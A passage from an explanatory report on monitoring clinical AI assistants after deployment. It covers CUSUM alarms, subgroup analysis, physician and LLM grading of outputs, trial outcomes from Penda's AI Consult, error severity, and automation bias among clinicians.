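Here x_t is this week's rate, μ is the baseline of 20%, and k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, here 1 point. The sum S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good weeks does not delay a later alarm. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h, here 8 points.

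| Week | Red rate (x) | x − μ − k | S | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 23% | 2 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 24% | 3 | 5 | No |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 9 | Yes |

The table also suggests that the change began around week two, since S was last at zero in week one. The investigator should check the change record for anything that happened around then, such as a new model or new instructions. If the record has nothing, the cause may be a malaria outbreak that has made more patients seriously ill.

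The values of k and h set a balance between false alarms and delay. The figures below come from a standard approximation, which assumes that the baseline is correct and that the weekly rates vary independently and follow a normal distribution:

| Method | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a lasting rise from 20% to 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit of 26% | About 740 weeks | About 44 weeks |
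| CUSUM with h = 8 | About 340 weeks | About 8 weeks |
| CUSUM with h = 10 | About 940 weeks | About 10 weeks |

The fixed limit is still worth keeping because it detects a sudden jump sooner. If the rate rose from 20% to 27% in one week, it would cross the limit at once, while S would reach only 6.

This version of the CUSUM detects only rises. A fall in red alerts can be just as worrying, because the assistant may have started missing dangerous cases. To detect a fall, the clinic runs a second sum with μ − x_t in place of x_t − μ.

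The baseline should come from a period when people had checked that the assistant worked properly, and it should stay fixed until someone decides to change it. If the software recalculates it every week from recent data, the baseline follows a slow decline and the alarm never triggers. The period also has to be long enough. For example, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, took their baseline from births in 2001 to 2004 before monitoring the health of newborns in 2005. A clinic with a new assistant has no such history, so it should treat early alarms as provisional.

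### Splitting the figures by site, patient group and version

An overall figure can hide a serious problem in a small group. In the New York pilot, Noori and colleagues studied an Epic model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss evening appointments, but 58.5% did. This is a failure of calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, so the failure had almost no effect on the overall average. The mix of services also differed, with women's health accounting for 42.2% of evening appointments and 5.9% of those at other times.

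In severe weather, more patients missed their appointments, and the model that predicted missed appointments showed poorer discrimination. Discrimination here is the chance that a patient who misses an appointment had a higher score than one who attends, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's discrimination was already weak at 0.646 and fell by up to 0.084 during weather events.

The New York team could measure both failures because a hospital knows the same day whether a patient has come. The outcome of a treatment recommendation may take weeks to emerge. Even without outcome data, a dashboard could have shown that the evening patients differed from the rest, which is a reason to check that group first.

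Splitting outputs into groups can reveal differences that have a harmless explanation. In the Vietnamese tetanus pilot, 39.8% of night alerts had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% of daytime alerts. Noori and colleagues suggest that daytime nursing disturbs the sensor readings and makes the model less certain. A clinic that compared a week of night shifts with a week of day shifts could mistake this difference for a change in the model.

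When a provider changes the model, the most useful comparison is between model versions, since the same clinics and patients appear in both groups. The dashboard should read the version from each event record and flag any new value, in case the provider did not announce the change. The comparison works best over the weeks just before and after the switch, because the patients may also change over longer periods.

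### False alarms from small groups and many charts

Each split leaves fewer cases, and rates in small groups swing widely by chance. If a proportion p of visits leads to a red alert and there are n visits a week, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 20%, this gives:

| Visits per week | Standard deviation | Three-sigma upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 points | 26% |
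| 100 | 4 points | 32% |
| 25 | 8 points | 44% |

The invented network's σ of 2 points thus corresponds to about 400 visits a week. A single clinic with 25 visits a week would get a false alarm every month or two if it used the same k and h. Scaling both values to the clinic's own σ solves that problem, but then the chart can detect only large changes. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, likewise warn that a hospital's volume and baseline failure rate influence CUSUM results, and that a fair evaluation must account for them.

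The Bern pilot produced an alarm that was probably false. Noori and colleagues compared BEACON's discrimination for men and women in consecutive 18-day periods and ran a CUSUM on the difference, with h at four standard deviations and k at half of one, the same proportions as in the example above. In early February 2026, the sum for circulatory failure reached 0.231, just over the threshold of 0.225, and then fell back. Noori and colleagues attribute the spike to small groups. Only 64 of the 212 patients were women, or about 11 per period. The baseline was also unreliable because it came from only two periods.

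The underlying concern remains even if that alarm is dismissed. Over the whole pilot, discrimination for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. A CUSUM detects changes, so it cannot detect a difference that was there from the start. To find one, the hospital has to compare the groups directly over a period with enough cases.

More charts produce more false alarms. Suppose a network of 15 clinics tracks 12 signals separately for adults and children, which makes 360 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 340 weeks on average, the network can expect about one a week. Staff who investigate a few of these and find nothing may stop looking, much as clinicians tire of pop-ups.

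One remedy is to combine data before splitting them. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an LLM for discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task has too few reports of missing information to stand out, but together the reports form a clear pattern, and the hospital finds that the model drops details when the input exceeds a certain length. The logic is sound because pooling increases the sample size, but it works only if the missing information has the same cause across tasks. Pooling data from 15 clinics, for example, would hide a broken scale at one of them.

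A small network might therefore set alarms on five or six pooled signals and use the splits to investigate when an alarm goes off. It should also have separate alarms for high-risk groups, such as infants, and for technical failures, which can be detected without statistics. For example, if a clinic's assistant returns no answers all morning, someone should call the clinic.

### Who responds to an alarm

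*State of the AI* describes a radiology department's workable routine for monitoring the AI tools it built. Software emails IT staff about technical failures. Each week, staff review dashboards of use, failures and data drift, which also go to managers and to the people who proposed each tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) assigns senior clinicians and safety teams to interpret trends, and adds reviews after incidents, sudden shifts and software updates.

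Clinics without such teams need something simpler. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to managing AI in heart care, suggests a monthly one-page report for each site that covers current performance, risks and actions taken. A nurse in charge could read it in a few minutes, but a monthly report is too slow for catching failed lookups.

Explaining an alarm often involves both the deployer and the provider. If refusals double overnight, the clinic can see the increase, but perhaps only the provider knows why. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing the monitoring duties explicitly when the hospital buys the system. Kellogg and colleagues add that someone must be accountable for finding the root cause, and concede that suitable alarm thresholds for LLMs have yet to be determined.

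Even large hospitals monitor only part of what their staff do with an assistant. Duke requires continuous automated checks for saved prompts that it approves for the whole health system. By August 2026, clinicians had used 752 saved prompts, and Duke had approved two of them for system-wide use. For prompts that one person uses, Duke relies on that person to check each answer.

### Why stable outputs can still be wrong

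A control chart won't flag an error that was present from the first day, because the error is part of the baseline. If the assistant has always ignored when weights were recorded, the share of low doses stays constant. Stanford's figures come close to this. An automated comparison with patients' records found an average of 2.49 unsupported claims per summary in July 2025 and 2.33 between September and December, which would be a nearly flat line on a control chart.

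Outputs can also stay the same when they should change. If a health ministry raised the recommended dose of amoxicillin and nobody updated the assistant's library, the assistant would keep citing the old guideline promptly and consistently. Every signal in the two tables would look normal, even though the amoxicillin doses based on that guideline were too low.

An alarm can also result from an improvement. When Shah, Hines and colleagues moved Hyperscribe to newer models, the median quality score of its notes rose from 83.3% to 94.7% in their experiments. A change that large would probably alter the length and content of the notes, and a control chart of either would not show whether the notes had become better or worse.

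The pneumonia case would have passed almost every check. The assistant answered within seconds, cited a real guideline and applied it correctly to the weight it had received. With 13 kg in the prompt, it might well have recommended two tablets seven times out of seven. Only the count of old weights would have included this child, as one case in that week's total.

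## How is the correctness of recommendations checked after deployment?

In the pneumonia case, nobody had recorded the child's current weight, so the log from the day of the visit could not show that the dose was too low. To check whether a recommendation was correct, a clinic needs evidence from outside the log, such as a doctor's opinion, a second examination, a laboratory test or news of the patient's recovery.

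Checking a recommendation against a guideline is not enough to show that it is correct. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed an LLM's recommendations in 20 cases. They judged that 95% of the recommendations fitted the guidelines but agreed with only 65%. In some cases the LLM had left out or misstated important clinical information.

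A clinic can choose between several sources of judgement:

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review of random charts | How common errors are | Reviewers see only what someone wrote down |
| Review triggered by risk | What went wrong in suspicious cases | Gives no overall error rate |
| LLM grader | A rating for every output at low cost | May share the assistant's blind spots |
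| Second examination or laboratory test | Whether the advice suited the patient | Expensive |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients did better | Many other causes; serious events are rare |
| Comparison with shadow mode | What happens without the advice | Some clinicians have to work without the tool |

### Zero unsafe outputs in 99 cases

In Penda's 2024 safety audit of the first version of AI Consult, the quality team scored the outputs in 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). Korom and colleagues report 64 scores of 5, 21 of 4 and 14 of 3. The team rated none of these outputs unsafe. The remaining visit had too little documentation to score.

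That does not mean that the true rate was zero. If a share p of all outputs is unsafe, a random sample of 99 contains none with probability (1 − p)⁹⁹. The highest p that still gives such a sample a 5% chance is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/99) = 3.0%

The audit is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases reviewed:

| Outputs reviewed, none unsafe | Upper 95% bound | Unsafe outputs per day at that bound, if the tool gives 1,000 a day |
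|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95 |
| 99 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every unsafe output, but a larger review of the same version casts doubt on that. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found harmful recommendations in 115 outputs (7.8%) and considered 37 of these (2.5% of all outputs) a major safety concern, but it also judged that 99% of the outputs agreed with local guidelines.

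Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If 7.8% of outputs contained harmful advice, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 99 outputs would include none. If 2.5% of outputs raised major concerns, 8% of such samples would include none of those, so the audit could easily have missed the worst cases by chance.

The two groups of reviewers also worked differently. Penda's team gave each output a single score, so a useful answer with one bad suggestion could still earn a four. The panel answered a separate question about harmful recommendations and counted minor ones. It also reviewed only the tool's most detailed type of response, and longer answers are more likely to contain a mistake.

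Some of the mistakes would be hard to spot without local knowledge. The tool expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes to "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although the reviewers considered that value normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Clinicians included 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations, in whole or in part, in their final notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by these recommendations. The panel also had safety concerns about 37% of the notes clinicians had written before seeing any advice, and judged that the tool had reduced the risk in 118 cases. An error count for the assistant therefore means little without a comparison with unassisted care.

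### Physician ratings with and without the tool

Penda's 2025 study compared clinicians who saw the tool's alerts with the half who did not. Korom and colleagues report that it covered 39,849 visits, but their totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. They read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and scored history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

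After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, the group with access to it had relative reductions of 16% in diagnostic errors and 13% in treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without it and 49% with it.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

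OpenAI funded the study and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. The raters did not know which group they were scoring, which protects against favouritism in individual scores, but both organisations had an interest in the result, so independent replication matters.

The raters often disagreed. Two physicians rated the same visit in 1,387 cases, and Korom and colleagues measured their agreement on whether there was an error with kappa:

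κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa values were between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. If two physicians each found treatment errors in half of all visits, they would agree on 50% of visits by chance, and on only 61% with a kappa of 0.22.

Physicians' verdicts averaged over thousands of visits can be informative, because random disagreements between physicians partly cancel out. One physician's verdict on a single visit is much weaker evidence. If that verdict could affect someone's job or a decision to switch off the assistant, two people should rate the case independently and a third should settle any disagreement.

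### Using the assistant's own flags to choose cases

Few clinics can afford to review thousands of random visits, so it is tempting to review only those the assistant flags. The physician ratings from Penda make it possible to test whether the flags point to the right visits. The table shows the share of visits with an error, by the colour of AI Consult's final response in that category:

| Category | Red | Yellow | Green |
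|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For treatment, a reviewer who reads 30 red visits can expect to find errors in about 20 of them. The physicians also found errors in a third of green visits, so a green flag does not rule out a treatment error. For investigations, the colour does not help a reviewer choose cases.

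A clinic that reviewed only red visits would overestimate its error rate and still miss most of its errors. For example, if 100 of 1,000 visits ended in red, 600 in yellow and 300 in green, Penda's rates of treatment errors would give 68 errors in the red visits, 324 in the yellow and 101 in the green. Of these 493 errors, 86% would be outside the red group.

The solution is to review some visits of each colour and weight the results:

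overall error rate = Σ (share of visits in the group × error rate in the group)

In this example, the result is 0.1 × 68.1% + 0.6 × 54.0% + 0.3 × 33.6% = 49%. The clinic can review a larger proportion of red visits than of green ones without distorting the estimate, as long as it picks visits at random within each colour.

Reviewing alerts also cannot reveal problems the assistant missed. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomised trial at Penda in which Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They rated 4.2% of these outputs somewhat or completely unsafe or inappropriate, a figure that does not account for missing alerts.

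Staff reports can fill part of this gap. During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed seven patient safety reports about visits in the group that had AI Consult. Korom and colleagues found that the tool had failed to suggest a safer alternative in three of these cases. In one, a patient in the first trimester of pregnancy received a drug that is unsafe at that stage. In another, a clinician overlooked a positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. In the third, a clinician wrongly diagnosed a child with a peptic ulcer.

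### LLM graders

An LLM can rate every visit instead of a sample. Korom and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, the same instructions as the physicians. For errors in history-taking, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians with a kappa of 0.28 and o3 with one of 0.31, compared with 0.26 between two physicians. By that measure, the models were about as good as another physician. But they mostly found a larger benefit from the tool:

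| Reduction in errors with the tool | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' more consistent ratings could be closer to the truth, because random disagreement among physicians makes a real difference between groups look smaller. Or the models could be giving higher ratings to notes that clinicians had written to satisfy another LLM. Korom and colleagues raise this second possibility, and it is serious because AI Consult also runs on an OpenAI model. More ratings would reduce random error but would not remove a preference that the grader shares with the assistant.

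Graders are more reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a patient's record supports each claim in a summary. Stanford already automates this check for ChatEHR, and the record contains all the evidence the check needs. In the pneumonia case, a grader given the same chart as the assistant would also have used 13 kg and would probably have approved the dose.

Korom and colleagues suggest using LLM ratings on a large scale once physicians have validated them on a subset. The overall error rate can then be estimated by weighting the error rates among failed and passed outputs by each group's share of the total. Suppose an LLM grader fails 100 of 1,000 outputs, and physicians who check a random sample from each group find errors in 60% of the failed outputs and 5% of those that passed. The estimated error rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%. Of the 105 expected errors, 45 are in outputs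 that the grader passed, so physicians would miss them if they checked only the failed outputs.

Newer models have replaced both graders in the Penda study, so a clinic should test its own grader before relying on it. The clinic should also log the grader's version and repeat the physician check whenever the version changes. Otherwise, the effect of a new grader could be mistaken for a change in the quality of care.

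### When reviewers see only the notes

Human reviewers can also mistake better notes for better care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless et al., 2026) tested this at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after receiving feedback from an LLM. A doctor separately examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, then rated both versions of the health worker's plan without knowing which was which.

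The study covered 660 visits, but only 491 count towards the doctors' ratings because of an early fault in how the software ordered the plans. Health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases after the feedback. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The researchers also offered laboratory tests at the clinics for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms, whether or not the doctor had ordered them. With the LLM's feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anaemia and urinary tract infection tests that would have come back negative. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

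This is probably because a chart reviewer can judge only whether a plan fits the notes. If a health worker never asks about a symptom, it is missing from the notes, so neither the LLM's feedback nor the reviewer's assessment can take it into account. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its feedback improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

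The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and the doctors at the clinics can also be wrong. It is still a strong reason not to rely on chart review alone, especially since Penda's notes also grew longer with the tool. A small clinic can run a simple version of this check by having a colleague re-examine a few randomly chosen patients before they leave. In the pneumonia case, reweighing 20 children might have uncovered the problem, which could not be confirmed from the notes.

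### Patient outcomes

The main outcome in the randomised trial of AI Consult was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues report treatment failure in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show a benefit.

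The raw failure rate was higher with the tool, giving an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted odds ratio is below 1, which favours the tool. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, which could matter a great deal because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. For example, Kawangware had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the group without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If clinics with sicker patients contributed more to one group, that group's raw failure rate would be higher whatever the tool did. A dashboard that showed only raw rates could easily mislead a manager.

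As in Kano, reviewers who read the notes were more positive, with the expert panel rating the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often in the group with the tool. The trial can't rule out that this helped patients a little, because it was only large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in its design or analysis.

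Detecting smaller effects takes far more patients. For a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂, a standard formula gives the number of patients in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% requires about 2,300 patients per group, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% requires about 10,800. In practice, more would be needed because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Even with these low estimates, a clinic with 100 visits a week would need almost a year to detect the first change and four years to detect the second. By then the provider would probably have replaced the model several times.

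Outcomes are also hard to collect. The trial lost fewer than 1% of its patients to follow-up, because research assistants phoned them on days 3 and 14 and tried again every day if nobody answered. Penda's routine calls in the earlier study reached only 39% of patients. Patients who are in hospital or have gone to another clinic may be less likely to answer, so the missing patients could be the ones with the worst outcomes.

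Some outcome measures can make bad care look good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate drugs sought further care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. They suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they expected. A clinic that measured success by how few patients sought care elsewhere would encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

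Without a trial, a clinic cannot reliably judge the advice by comparing outcomes for patients whose clinicians accepted it with outcomes for those whose clinicians overrode it. Clinicians may override more often when a patient is very ill, so those patients could do worse even if every override was right.

### Comparison with shadow mode

Shadow mode offers a fairer comparison if the deployer randomly chooses which clinicians see the advice, as Penda did in the earlier study. In the later trial, the tool was off for the control group, so there were no hidden alerts to compare.

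An assistant can also run in shadow mode for everyone before launch. Reviewers can then focus on cases where its hidden advice differed from the clinician's decision. They shouldn't assume the clinician was right, because the panel at Penda often had concerns about clinicians' own notes. However, shadow mode doesn't test how clinicians would respond to the advice, and even correct warnings don't help if clinicians dismiss them.

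Hidden alerts also create an ethical problem. Korom and colleagues describe three patient safety reports from the shadow-mode group in which the tool had raised red alerts that might have prevented the lapse. One concerned a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, who died. The hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Before using shadow mode, a deployer should decide whether someone will read the most serious alerts in time to act. Intervening makes the comparison less clean, but that is worth accepting if it can save a life.

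### Grading errors by severity

Clinics should report severe errors separately, because an error rate counts a spelling mistake and a fatal dose equally, and an average harm score can hide the few most serious cases. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward round records for patients with acute poisoning. Average harm scores were low for both LLMs and physicians, but 3.1% of DeepSeek's records and 2% of ChatGPT's had a high potential for harm, compared with 0.8% of the physicians'.

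*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple way to classify errors. Doctors compared 450 LLM-written notes with the consultation transcripts, sentence by sentence. A sentence in the note that the transcript didn't support was a hallucination, and a relevant sentence missing from the note was an omission. Either was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

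| Error | Sentences affected | Of which major |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 84 (44%) |
| Omission | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 286 (17%) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions, so reviewers who look only for false statements would miss most of the serious errors. These figures apply to note-writing, not to treatment advice, where omissions may be harder to find because there is no transcript to compare with.

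The classification also helps to test software changes. Asgari and colleagues tried having the model extract facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. They dropped this approach because it produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under an earlier prompt.

For treatment advice, reviewers should also rate the likelihood of harm separately from its severity, as the critical care physicians did in the breathing support review. A rare allergic reaction may be unlikely but fatal, whereas a slightly low dose may be common and usually harmless. A review form for the pneumonia case might look like this:

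| Question | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| Type of error | Dose too low; date of the weight omitted from the answer |
| Could it change treatment? | Yes, so major |
| Severity of possible harm | Moderate: the pneumonia could persist or get worse |
| Likelihood of harm | Low to moderate |
| Did it reach the patient? | Yes, the clinical officer ordered two tablets |
| Where did it start? | Old weight in the chart |
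| How did the reviewer find out? | New weight at the return visit |

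## Does a recorded approval show that a clinician exercised judgement?

A hospital that relies on clinicians to catch an assistant's mistakes often has only the record of their approvals as evidence that they do so. An approval doesn't prove that the clinician would have caught an error, because a clinician can accept advice without reviewing it, or review it and still miss a mistake.

In the pneumonia case, the clinical officer pressed "Accept" 71 seconds after the recommendation appeared. The officer may have spent that time reading the recommendation or talking to the child's mother. Reading it would not have been enough to catch the error, because the screen did not show when the child had been weighed. The officer would have had to weigh the child or notice that two tablets were too few for a four-year-old.

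A clinician who approves hundreds of answers a week has probably not checked each one. Noori and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration's view that clinicians cannot feasibly oversee everything a generative AI system produces.

### Two clinicians with the same acceptance rate

Suppose an assistant gives two clinicians 1,000 recommendations each, and 50 in each set are wrong. Clinician A accepts a random 95% of the recommendations without reading any. Clinician B checks every one and rejects only the 50 wrong ones.

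| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations accepted | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) |
| Correct recommendations accepted | About 903 of 950 (95%) | 950 of 950 (100%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | About 47 of 50 (95%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |

A dashboard of acceptance rates or a count of overrides would show no difference between them. Both have 50 overrides, but nearly all of A's were of good advice.

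The overall rate depends on the share of wrong recommendations (e) and on how often the clinician accepts correct ones (a_c) and wrong ones (a_w):

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × a_c + e × a_w

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, a clinician who goes from catching every error to catching none raises the acceptance rate by only five percentage points. The fewer mistakes the assistant makes, the less the overall rate can be used to judge how clinicians handle them.

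It is more useful to compare how often clinicians accept correct recommendations with how often they accept wrong ones, so someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong. These rates are hard to estimate for one clinician because each sees few wrong recommendations. At Penda, Korom and colleagues report a median of 395 visits per clinician with the tool over eleven weeks. If 5% of those visits had included a wrong recommendation, the median clinician would have seen about 20. Someone who accepted ten of the 20 could have a true acceptance rate for wrong advice of anywhere between 30% and 70%. A clinic network can estimate both rates for its whole staff, but rarely for an individual.

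### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors when too few occur naturally. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

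The physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only in the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted difference in those cases would be about 23 points.

The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Participants were far more likely to make an accurate decision when the AI support was correct, but incorrect support made them less accurate than they were alone.

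Experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from an LLM, and real errors would probably be less frequent, but clinicians usually do see an assistant get many answers right before it makes a serious mistake, as these radiologists did.

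A hospital also cannot assume that clinicians will learn from the results of treating patients when to distrust the assistant. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians struggled to learn from the treatment results, which contradicted the labels.

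These experiments mostly concern errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of LLMs that check software for security flaws, distinguishes these from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Errors of omission leave no approval in the log because the clinician received no advice to approve. An approval record cannot show, for example, that a clinician became less careful after seeing a green check mark.

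### How often would the clinician have made the same mistake?

A clinician who accepts wrong advice might have made the same error without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family physicians in Madrid and simulated patients. The assistant displayed its suggested diagnoses in 140 consultations. In the other 120 it produced them in the background, much as in shadow mode.

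The physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's incorrect leading suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the suggestion was on the screen and in 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from no effect to a large one. At the hidden group's rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have occurred without the advice, but a reviewer with only the approval log might have attributed all 29 to automation bias.

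The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the assistant was wrong far more often than it should be in routine use. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### When clinicians catch the errors

Physicians often resist bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from an assistant called CORA and the texts it cited. After rating whether each text supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

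Chanda and colleagues found that physicians who were initially wrong adopted CORA's correct answer in 110 of 171 cases (64%). When physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). This is evidence of judgement, because physicians who simply deferred to CORA would have kept almost none of those correct answers.

The citations made a large difference to both figures:

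| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A citation on the right disease or drug could make a wrong answer look well founded. The result for wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The physicians were also answering written multiple-choice questions, with no patient waiting.

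Studies also disagree on whether explanations help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for LLM second opinions, describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Visual explanations did not remove the effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, found a benefit from some written explanations. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade press article on the study, reports that participants received GPT-4's advice with its errors uncorrected. Those who received step-by-step reasoning did better than those who received a single diagnosis or a list of five.

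One plausible reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A clinician can easily check "13 kg, measured 10 March 2025" against the child in the room, but a coloured patch on an X-ray may not be as easy to check.

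Warnings can help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with access to advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own, because the other LLMs could make the same mistake and the light would then be green.

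### Better evidence of review

A log can hold stronger evidence than a click on "Accept", but each kind has a price:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | Ethical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on screen | That a response was too fast for anyone to have read the answer | Very low | Constant timing of staff |
| Sources opened | That the clinician displayed a guideline or chart item | Low | Clicks made for the record take time from patients |
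| Clinician's own assessment, recorded first | Whether the decision changed after the advice | Extra work in every case where it applies | Delays the advice and records clinicians' own mistakes |
| Edits | What the clinician changed | Storage and comparison of two versions | Staff may fear that every correction counts for or against them |
| Test cases with known errors | How often clinicians catch errors | Writing the cases, and staff time | Deception, and danger if a planted error reaches a patient |

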